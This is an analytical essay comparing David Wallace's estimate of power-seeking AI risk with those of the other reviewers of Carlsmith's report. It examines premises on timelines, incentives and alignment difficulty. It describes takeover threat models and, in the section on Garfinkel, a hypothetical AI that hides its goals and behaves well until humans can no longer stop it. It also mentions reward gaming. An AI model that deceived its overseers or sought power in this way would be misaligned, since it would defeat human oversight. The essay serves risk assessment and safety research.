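# David Wallace's estimate of AI risk compared with those of the other reviewers of Carlsmith's report

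## The report, its reviewers and their estimates

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, finished a report on one way artificial intelligence might ruin humanity's future. In this scenario, people build AI systems that pursue flawed objectives, and the systems take power from humans and keep it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the scenario into six premises, assigned each a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance that it happens by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to do the same. Twelve of their reviews are public, and their estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, estimated 2%.

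Carlsmith wanted to set out the central argument for worrying about misaligned AI so that people could dispute each part. He put less weight than some earlier writers on sudden leaps in capability and on a single actor coming to dominate the world, and he avoided modelling AI systems as maximisers of a utility function. He picked 2070 because many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims hold. Loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defined an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. His estimate covers only catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with AI systems' objectives lead the systems to pursue power in ways their designers did not intend. It excludes cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves.

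### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A system that excelled at hacking but was mediocre at engineering could qualify if it also planned and had such a model.

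The premises, with the short names that Carlsmith and the reviewers use for them, are these:

1. Timelines: by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet after deployment, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
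4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems will engage in misaligned power-seeking that together causes more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises hold. A reviewer who puts disempowerment at 75% may therefore still think an AI takeover unlikely, because the 75% applies only to a world in which people have built APS systems, safe ones have proved much harder to make than dangerous ones that look fine, and the dangerous ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

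### How Carlsmith reached 5%

Carlsmith gave timelines 65%. This figure came from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy studies. He did not argue for it in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He gave incentives 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks people want AI to do. The remaining 20% mainly reflected the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work without amounting to an APS system.

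He found alignment difficulty harder to judge, and gave it 40%. He expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to make with anything like current machine learning, in which developers select systems for their measured behaviour and do not directly control or understand the systems' objectives. He was much less sure that a dangerous system would look like a desirable one, since ordinary testing should expose many faults unless the system managed to hide them.

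Carlsmith put the probability of high-impact failures at 65%. He thought that if dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, some of the less careful actors will deploy them. He weighed this against the warning shots he expected to come first (smaller AI failures that alert people in time to prevent a larger one) and the strong interest companies and governments have in avoiding trillion-dollar mistakes. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the end of human control, and he put the chance of going from one to the other at 40%. He gave the last premise 95% but admitted that he had not thought about it very much.

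The multiplication is then:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The running product is 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 13.5% after four, 5.4% after five and 5.1% after six. The two factors of 40% account for most of the reduction, together dividing the total by more than six.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold these numbers "very lightly", and his own estimates varied widely. Low-end values for the premises gave him about 1%, and high-end values about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He also regarded the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for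 such cases. Recasting the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, again gave roughly 5%, but this is weak confirmation because he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not publish new values for the six premises, so the reviewers' values still have to be compared with those behind his original 5% estimate.

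### Who the reviewers were

Open Philanthropy used a questionnaire to ask its reviewers for a probability on each premise. Carlsmith posted the reviews whose authors agreed to publication and inserted his own replies in some of them. Most date from 2021. He added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, more than half a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the twelve reviewers did not all have the same evidence about AI progress. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this form.

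Four of the ten named reviewers are academic philosophers: Wallace; Levinstein, who was at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign when his review appeared; Christian Tarsney, who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute; and David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University. Thorstad has continued his criticism in later papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) challenges attempts to give the argument a mathematical form. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) disputes the argument's underlying claim of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, including power.

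Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long warned of AI catastrophe. He published his review separately, as *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (Soares 2021), with Carlsmith's replies included throughout. Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who later joined OpenAI's policy staff and then left the company. Lifland is also a forecaster and a founder of the group Samotsvety. Neel Nanda later did research at Google DeepMind. Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance and had already criticised the older arguments for AI risk in detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an economist by training, later worked on alignment at OpenAI. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist.

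Wallace's background was further from AI risk than that of most of the other reviewers. According to his web page, *David Wallace*, he has a doctorate in physics from Oxford, spent twenty-two years there as a student, researcher and faculty member, and moved first to the University of Southern California and then to Pittsburgh, where he holds the Mellon Chair in Philosophy of Science. Much of his work defends the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum theory, the subject of his book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). He lists decision theory among his other interests, but not AI.

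### The estimates

Carlsmith gathered the answers in a public spreadsheet. The table below lists them from the highest total to the lowest, followed by the reviewers' median for each column, Carlsmith's original figures, and the figures from a group of professional-grade forecasters who later answered a similar survey.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total by 2070 |
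|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | merged | 95%, given timelines only | 95% for the last three together | merged | merged | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
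| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (or >0.99%) | 50% | no answer | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Median of reviewers | 70% | 80% | 57.5% | 65% | 50% | 85% | 2.75% |
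| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Soares did not give a separate probability for each premise. He gave 85% for timelines, 95% for something like alignment difficulty (assuming only that APS systems are feasible), and 95% for everything that follows, which multiply to 77%. The column medians therefore include him only under timelines and the total. Anonymous 2 may have misread the catastrophe premise, as Carlsmith notes, and this reviewer's timelines answer could mean either more than 99% or more than 0.99%. The medians use the first reading and treat this reviewer's bounds as estimates. Lifland's 30% covers only power-seeking AI. He gave 35–40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

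Kokotajlo's six factors multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. He had worried that splitting an event into many steps makes it look too improbable (the alleged "multiple-stage fallacy"). For most of the other reviewers, the total matches the product to within rounding.

The spreadsheet also has a column of main objections, where Carlsmith summarized each review in his own words. His entry for Wallace begins with "Longer timelines", which is a useful guide to where the two disagreed but not a quotation from Wallace.

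### Wallace in the middle

Wallace's five factors give 10% × 80% × 30% × 95% × 75% = 1.7%, which appears in the total column as 2%. He left the catastrophe premise blank, in effect treating disempowerment as a catastrophe. With Carlsmith's 95% for that premise, the product would be 1.6%, which still rounds to 2%. With the superforecasters' 40%, it would be 0.7%.

Of the twelve totals, six are higher than Wallace's 2%, at 3.5% or more, four are lower, at 0.5% or less, and Anonymous 1's is also 2%. The median is 2.75%, halfway between 2% and 3.5%, so Wallace is just below the middle. He stays near the middle under small changes to which reviewers are counted. The median rises to 3.5% without Anonymous 2, whose answers are the most doubtful, and falls to 2% without the two reviews that arrived late.

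The mean of the twelve reviewers' estimates is about 17%, more than eight times Wallace's figure, and nine of the reviewers are below it. It is this high almost entirely because of Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose estimates add up to 172 of the group's roughly 201 percentage points. The sceptics' estimates cannot lower the mean nearly as much, because a probability cannot go below zero. If Thorstad had written 1% instead of 0.00002%, the mean would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The median does not depend on how far the extreme estimates are from the middle, so it would still be 2.75% if Soares had answered 10%.

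A geometric mean, which averages the totals by their ratios, gives about 1%, which puts Wallace above the average. The two tiny totals at the bottom pull this mean down. Someone who trusted all twelve reviewers equally and wanted a single probability to act on would have some reason to prefer the 17%. But rank is a better guide to whether Wallace was an unusually confident sceptic, and by rank he was an ordinary member of this group. The group was small and chosen by Open Philanthropy, so its median does not show what experts in general believed.

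Wallace's answers on individual premises are much more unusual than his total. His 10% on timelines is the lowest estimate for that premise, unless Anonymous 2 really meant 0.99%. His 95% on high-impact failures is the highest anyone gave for that premise on its own, above even Kokotajlo's 90%. On disempowerment, only Kokotajlo, Anonymous 1 and Lifland went higher than his 75%.

### The superforecasters

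In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, funded by Open Philanthropy, gave nearly the same questionnaire to 21 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. They first answered alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another. Some more superforecasters joined them there. The figures in the table are the medians of everyone's last forecasts as of May 2023.

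On the premises up to alignment difficulty, the superforecasters were somewhat more pessimistic than Carlsmith and close to the median reviewer. They differed from both on the remaining three, giving 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. The product of their six medians is 0.2%, but their median estimate of the overall risk was 1%. These figures can differ because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products, and because forecasters who estimate the overall risk directly may not simply multiply.

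The superforecasters and Wallace reached nearly the same totals, 1% and 2%, for almost opposite reasons. The superforecasters thought APS systems very likely by 2070 but expected humanity to contain the damage. Wallace doubted that the systems would be feasible by then, but expected catastrophe from any that were deployed with bad objectives.

The superforecasters' answers suggest that the first premise is loosely worded. They gave APS systems by 2070 a probability of 80%, but on a separate question they gave artificial general intelligence by the same year only 40%. The definitions differ, so the answers are compatible, though Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justifies so large a gap. He lowered his own estimate of the risk only somewhat in response to the exercise, because the written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions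 about the distant future, and he regarded the catastrophe premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which a forecasting record counts for less.

### Wallace's signature

Two years after the first reviews, Wallace signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatory list gives his Pittsburgh chair with his name. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) name him, David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett among the notable philosophers who signed. Carlsmith, Levinstein, Kokotajlo, Soares and Nanda also signed.

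Wallace's 2% estimate is consistent with his signing the statement. A 2% chance of permanent catastrophe within half a century is far more than any regulator would accept from a dam or a reactor, and a person can think the danger unlikely and still want governments to work on it. But his signature is poor evidence of what probability he had in mind by 2023, because the statement gives no probability or date and covers extinction from AI by any route, including human misuse, which Carlsmith's questionnaire excluded.

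## Whether such systems will be built by 2070

Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also thought it unlikely, at 25% and 30%, while most of the others gave between 55% and 90%. These estimates are a poor guide to how worried each reviewer was overall. Thorstad, whose overall risk estimate is the lowest, expected the systems sooner than Carlsmith did, and Anonymous 1 reached the same overall estimate as Wallace, 2%.

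Wallace's estimate of 10% was low for 2021 but not absurd. Carlsmith wrote that anything below about 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident". He cited a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, based on estimates of the brain's computing power and trends in machine learning, that put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first publicly known artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2038. Experts surveyed in 2017 were less consistent, and their answers depended on the wording of the question. Their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was more than 30% or more than 50%, but for the full automation of labour by the same year it was only 3% or 10%. Someone who trusted the lowest of these answers could have arrived at 10%, although full automation of labour requires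 much more than an APS system, which only has to excel at some set of powerful tasks.

Carlsmith gives no reason for the 10% in his summary of Wallace's review, so inferring Wallace's reasons from the number and the summary is partly guesswork. Carlsmith does mention Wallace's suspicion that people will learn how to build such systems at about the same time as they learn how the systems' motives work. That would fit a belief that APS systems need new ideas, not just more of the machine learning of 2021.

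In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) explained his 25% estimate. He thought most of the difficulty lay in strategic awareness. He considered the long-range planning an AI would need to deceive people throughout testing and deployment much harder than human-level language ability, so he expected APS systems to arrive later than other very capable AI. He added that he was no expert on this. Carlsmith agreed that such planning does not follow directly from human-level language models, but replied that he was forecasting more advanced systems.

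Garfinkel gave 30% without a reason in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, though he questioned the definition. Thousands of people and many programs work on something like the International Space Station, so he suggested that AI that automated this kind of engineering might be a loose network of models rather than one system with plans of its own. Soares forecast his own category instead of Carlsmith's, AI that can reason long and deeply enough to reach dangerous technologies such as self-spreading nanomachines. He also thought agentic planning was a weaker condition than Carlsmith did. The estimates may therefore range from 10% to 90% partly because the reviewers had different systems in mind.

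### The estimates once the systems are feasible

Leaving out the timelines estimate gives a reviewer's chance of disempowerment if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070. For Wallace this is

80% × 30% × 95% × 75% ≈ 17%

and for Carlsmith

80% × 40% × 65% × 40% ≈ 8%.

The table below does the same for the other reviewers, then multiplies each result by 65%, Carlsmith's probability that such systems will be built by 2070. It omits Soares and Anonymous 2, who did not give a separate probability for every premise.

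| | Own timelines estimate | Disempowerment if the systems are feasible | Disempowerment with timelines at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 58% | 38% |
| Lifland | 65% | 49% | 32% |
| Wallace | 10% | 17% | 11% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 17% | 11% |
| Nanda | 65% | 14% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 8% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 8% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 4% | 3% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 4% | 2% |
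| Garfinkel | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00003% | 0.00002% |

If the premise that such systems will be built by 2070 is left out, Wallace's risk estimate moves from joint seventh highest among the twelve reviewers to fourth, behind those of Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland. His probability for that premise is less than a sixth of Carlsmith's, but his probability of disempowerment if it holds is twice as high, so his total is about a third of Carlsmith's. Swapping their probabilities for the premise would raise Wallace's total from 2% to 11% and lower Carlsmith's from 5% to 0.8%.

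Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also had long timelines, but the swap changes their totals much less. Even if APS systems were certain to be feasible, their other answers would imply only about a 2% and a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, respectively. Aschenbrenner himself said that his two main disagreements with Carlsmith were about how easily people could correct a failure and how bad it would be if they could not. Among the reviewers with low totals, only Wallace's is low mainly because of timelines.

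The swap assumes that Wallace would have kept his other answers if he had expected APS systems sooner. He might have changed them, particularly the one on alignment difficulty. The date within the period also matters, because systems built in 2030 and 2069 both satisfy the premise, but the later date leaves 39 more years for safety research. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, and the possibility that "we have more time than I expect" accounts for most of his 23% chance of survival.

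### Whether anyone would want them

Wallace, Carlsmith, Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Tarsney all put the incentives premise at 80%, so it explains none of the difference between their overall risk estimates. The other answers ranged from 20% (Thorstad) to 90% (Kokotajlo and Lifland), with Nanda at 50%.

The disagreement is about whether valuable work requires systems that plan and understand power. Carlsmith listed several reasons why it might not, including that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need either ability, and that the danger of such systems is a reason to build something else. But he also argued that planning is useful, that training a planner may be the easiest way to get good performance, and that planning may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it.

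Aschenbrenner found usefulness the most persuasive of these. An AI that only answers questions still needs people to act on the answers, so he thought explosive economic growth would probably require APS systems. Garfinkel accepted the 80% but told Open Philanthropy that systems that plan are not inherently more useful than systems that only learn. With enough practice games, a version of the Go program AlphaGo that never looked ahead could match the standard one. In most fields, though, nobody can supply that much practice, so some of the experience has to be simulated. Carlsmith replied that some tasks seem to need planning however a system learned. His example was arriving on a new planet and having to build a working car from whatever materials are there within a time limit.

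Kokotajlo thought even 80% was too cautious. He compared Carlsmith to someone in 1960 who would not go above 90% on whether computers would have military uses, because military technology is hard to predict. It had been hard to predict whether battleships or carriers would prevail, but it was easy to predict that computers would be useful for something. Thorstad's 20% may reflect his complaint that Carlsmith had not made clear what counts as agentic planning or how much strategic awareness an APS system needs. Carlsmith's summary of Nanda's review gives no reason for the 50%.

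The premise has little effect on the totals. Replacing Wallace's answer with Nanda's 50% would lower his total from 1.7% to 1.1%, and using Thorstad's 20% would lower it to 0.4%. Raising Thorstad's answer to 80% would leave his total below one in a million. Events since 2021 have favoured the higher estimates for this premise. AI companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years.

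### Kokotajlo's case from scaling

The fullest argument about timelines took place in the comments under Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Kokotajlo had written an essay on what people could build with twelve orders of magnitude more computing power, a trillion times as much as the largest training runs of the time used. One of his imagined systems was a vastly enlarged language model and another a vastly enlarged game-player. His argument had three steps:

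1. Language models had been improving along straight lines on graphs as developers made them larger, and new abilities had appeared along the way, such as learning a task from a few examples. Extending those lines by twelve orders of magnitude makes transformative AI likely, at perhaps 80%.
2. Anyone who accepts this should put about 40% on six orders of magnitude being enough. Otherwise nearly all the probability sits just short of twelve, and nobody can tell two such outlandish scenarios apart that precisely.
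3. Developers were on course to cover five or six of those orders of magnitude in the 2020s, where before 2010 they would have covered one or two in a decade.

Kokotajlo's final estimate was a 50% chance of APS systems by 2030. Carlsmith had worried that the same method would have produced false alarms in earlier decades. Kokotajlo answered that earlier forecasters had no scaling trends to extend. He added that experts in 2010, given a description of his enlarged language model, would have doubted that it could write grammatical English.

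Carlsmith accepted something close to the second step but started from a lower probability. He put the probability that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough at 65%, and that six would be enough at 25%, which came to about 20% by 2030. Both men expected the scaling trends to continue for a while, but Carlsmith doubted that higher scores on the usual tests would amount to an APS system. He pointed to DeepMind's results with its language model Gopher, where size had helped much less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, and smaller models had done better on some mathematics tests. Kokotajlo said the difference between 20% and 50% mattered little for decisions. Carlsmith thought it could matter, particularly if an early arrival is also more dangerous.

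Both estimates are far from Wallace's. Carlsmith, the more cautious of the two, gave twice as much probability to APS systems by 2030 as Wallace gave to them by 2070. The scaling argument assumes that the ideas of the 2020s are enough, and someone with Wallace's estimate could dispute this. When Kokotajlo sketched what he took Carlsmith's view to be, he gave 10% to the possibility that even fifty more orders of magnitude would not be enough without new ideas. To reach Wallace's 10% by 2070, someone would have to consider this the most likely case and also expect the new ideas to take half a century.

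### The definition and the systems of 2026

Five years later, mathematics has become one of the strongest subjects for AI. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. This does not quite contradict DeepMind's finding that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in mathematics, because developers also changed how they train models and let them reason at length before answering.

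The olympiad scores are some evidence of advanced capability, the first part of Carlsmith's definition. But Carlsmith meant systems that more or less fully automate a task such as scientific research, and solving problems set by someone else is only one part of research. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research to pursue, on tasks with verifiable outcomes. The group does not, however, think AI can yet replace human engineers even in programming, and one of its forecasters finds it plausible that weak judgement and imperfect alignment will become the bottleneck.

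Agentic planning was never a demanding requirement. In 2021 Carlsmith already counted AlphaGo as meeting it, though he was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, and about language models like GPT-3. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that the most relevant evidence on whether planning emerges by itself would be models that perform dramatically better with more "time to think". Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, do perform this way, but their developers trained them to reason at length, so they are weaker evidence that planning emerges by itself. Software agents that make a plan, carry it out and revise it are also now ordinary tools. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the estimated speed-up in coding from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, though employees probably overestimate it and Kokotajlo's own figure is 2 times.

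The remaining property is strategic awareness, which Aschenbrenner expected to come last. Carlsmith suggested testing for it by asking the system what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. A system with strategic awareness can answer about as well as a person can, and it uses the same knowledge in making its plans. Leading chatbots easily answer that well. It is harder to establish whether they use the knowledge in planning, because a good answer to a question about power does not show whether the system considers power when it plans something else. Today's systems also do not clearly have the years-long foresight that Aschenbrenner had in mind, but Carlsmith's definition does not require it.

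### Later forecasts

Aschenbrenner has changed his mind the most. In 2021 he estimated a 25% chance that APS systems would be built by 2070, but in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* he argued that AGI could well arrive by 2027.

Lifland's forecast has also changed a lot. In 2022 he put the probability of transformative AI within ten years at 10–15%. He and Kokotajlo now forecast a narrower milestone they call the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to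 mid-2030.

Kokotajlo's estimate has changed much less over the whole period, since his median for APS systems was already 2030 when he reviewed Carlsmith. For a time, he expected them sooner. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and Kokotajlo set the timeline of *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid automation, close to what Kokotajlo's median was when they began writing. They now estimate that real progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

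Their next update, later in 2026, moved the dates slightly closer again. One of its methods, simple enough to do by hand, subtracts one from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assumes that the remainder doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median values are a twofold speed-up today, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speed-up for an Automated Coder. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Extrapolations from company revenue and from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project finds this agreement somewhat encouraging but concedes that its forecasters may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their views. A third member of the group puts the probability of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

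These forecasters were already among the more worried people in the field, and an Automated Coder need not be an APS system. But they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which suits Carlsmith's first premise, about what is possible, better than a forecast of what governments will allow. Their forecasts could also be thirty years too early and the premise would still come true. Defending 10% in late 2026 means expecting the remaining weaknesses to outlast four more decades of research. That is possible, but it is hard to see why it should be nine times as likely as researchers fixing them. If the premise deserves about 90% instead, Wallace's other answers imply a risk of 15%.

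## How hard it is to give such systems safe goals

That 15% still depends on Wallace's other low answer, his 30% for alignment difficulty. Carlsmith gave this premise 40%. Garfinkel gave it 15% and Thorstad 0.1%, while most of the other reviewers gave it between 50% and 80%.

Under Carlsmith's premise, a system with odd or mistaken goals still counts as safe if it never seeks power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually meets. He expected even this to be hard to achieve, for two main reasons. First, developers reward something they can measure in place of what they want, and a system that pursues the measure hard enough can break the correlation between the two. In one experiment, people rewarded a robot for grasping an object, and it learned to look as if it was grasping it. Second, training selects systems that perform well without determining why they perform well. Evolution selected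 humans for passing on their genes, but few people care about that for its own sake.

### Wallace's two points

According to Carlsmith's summary of Wallace's review, Wallace suspected that understanding an AI's goals and motivations is closely connected with understanding how to make an APS system at all. He also doubted that people would teach AI systems goals through anything as crude as training data.

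If the first point were true, there would be no long period in which people could build APS systems but not steer them. Anyone who knew how to build a system that makes and follows long plans would also know a good deal about how it represents the goals of those plans. The second point would weaken both of Carlsmith's reasons, because misleading rewards and unpredictable results of selection are problems with training, and they would matter much less to someone who could specify a goal in another way.

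Neither point is obviously right. Creatures that plan evolved without anyone understanding how to build them, so capability doesn't strictly require understanding, though engineers may not have as much time as evolution had. Anonymous 1 made a point much like Wallace's first, that greater capability may require better control over AI decision-making, but still put alignment difficulty at 80%. The control that makes a system useful may not be enough to stop it from seeking power. Wallace's 30% already allows considerable probability for this, and replacing it with Carlsmith's 40% would raise his total only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

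### Garfinkel's case for training

Garfinkel called this premise his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. He accepted one version of instrumental convergence, that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best course of action includes harmful ways of gaining power. But Carlsmith's report used a different version, in which an APS system that misbehaves at all because of faulty objectives will very probably also seek power in some circumstances, and Garfinkel could not see why this would be true.

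His counterexample was a planning system that learns from human feedback. Its developers don't want it to kill its overseers or walk through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They punish anything close to violence in many situations, so the system learns to rate violent plans very low. But the training environment has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it sometimes uses the fire exits but still harms nobody, so its objectives are faulty in a way that has nothing to do with power.

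Carlsmith found the example useful. He replied that objectives about outcomes seem more closely tied to power-seeking than objectives about which actions to avoid, and that he had meant his report to cover both. He also thought Garfinkel might be right to ask how likely a system is to seek power, rather than first asking about misalignment in general.

Garfinkel's other main example was a toy car that cannot plan. At the first step it either turns its engine on or leaves it off. With the engine on, it can change its speed at every later step. Only one trajectory leaves the engine off, so nearly every objective defined over trajectories favours turning it on. But consistent negative feedback would soon teach the car to leave it off. Giving the car much finer control of its speed would create many more trajectories that need the engine, without making the training any harder. The number of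 objectives that favour seeking power is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to train a system not to seek it.

Garfinkel considered two ways training might fail for a real APS system, a harder case than the toy car. First, a system that has only seen "EXIT" in green paint might ignore the word in red. But he thought an error of this kind would have to be enormous to turn a system that has learned to avoid all coercion into one that conquers the world. Very few possible behaviours amount to successful conquest, and a random error is unlikely to produce one. Second, people might reward the wrong thing, as they did with the robot. But between a helpful personal assistant and a competent conqueror there are many kinds of behaviour that look like clumsy attempts at conquest, and people would have to keep rewarding those for a long time.

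Wallace was less confident about systems that plan. A system that had to learn to take over the world by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bike, would be stopped before it got far. A system that rehearses its actions in an internal simulation could make its early mistakes there, where its developers might not see them.

Carlsmith's main reply was that developers may reward good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning. Suppose training gives a science AI the goal of learning as much science as it can. The system works out that people would stop it if it hurt anyone now, and that it will learn more by behaving well until people can no longer stop it. Its developers reward this good behaviour, which also strengthens the reasoning behind it, and the system never makes a clumsy attempt at conquest.

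This is a good answer to Garfinkel, but it requires several things to go wrong together. Training has to produce an objective of this kind, patience has to be worthwhile for the system, and the developers have to miss the deception. Carlsmith admitted it was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. One of his main sources of optimism was that developers might succeed in training directly against power-seeking. He told Soares he gave some probability to "maybe they just do what you train them to do", but he worried about loopholes. A system that has learned not to murder people might freeze them instead, and developers cannot forbid everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want their systems to do things like learn useful information.

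The two men also drew different lessons from evolution. Garfinkel pointed out that human evolution often rewarded violence. He recalled that, on high estimates of ancient violence, people who passed on their genes may have committed about 0.25 murders each on average. AI developers would almost never reward murder, and they could regularly reward a system for letting people switch it off. Carlsmith had meant the analogy to show only that selecting for a result need not produce an agent that aims at it. The two points are compatible, because evolution is good evidence that trained systems may end up with unintended goals but not that those goals will be violent.

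Garfinkel also distrusted talk of an AI's "objectives", because it suggests something single-minded. His example was a human couch potato, who makes plans and understands power but mostly stays at home playing video games. He argued that if developers picture each objective as a powerful rocket strapped to the system, keeping it on the couch seems like a terrifying balancing act, but people don't think of human couch potatoes that way. Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that the harder task is to build one that also outperforms humans at science, strategy and hacking. But he granted that people who are very good at science can be rather like couch potatoes.

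Garfinkel noted that some failures are unnatural for a technology. Anyone can make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident. He thought it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a crashing plane. At 15%, he leaned towards the trousers, though he had assumed that only fairly serious power-seeking counted. Using Carlsmith's 40% instead would raise his total risk estimate from 0.4% to 1.1%.

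### Thorstad's demand for an argument

Thorstad's 0.1% is less than a hundredth of any other answer. In 2021 he objected that Carlsmith had given too little positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he develops this objection in his 2026 paper. He separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but its defenders usually argue only for the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

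He does not think misalignment fills the gap. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but to be dangerous it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that this harm hardly mattered. The known failures of training are nowhere near this bad, and many involve very simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys instead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives every living person tumours so that it can cure cancer faster. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were such a system. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

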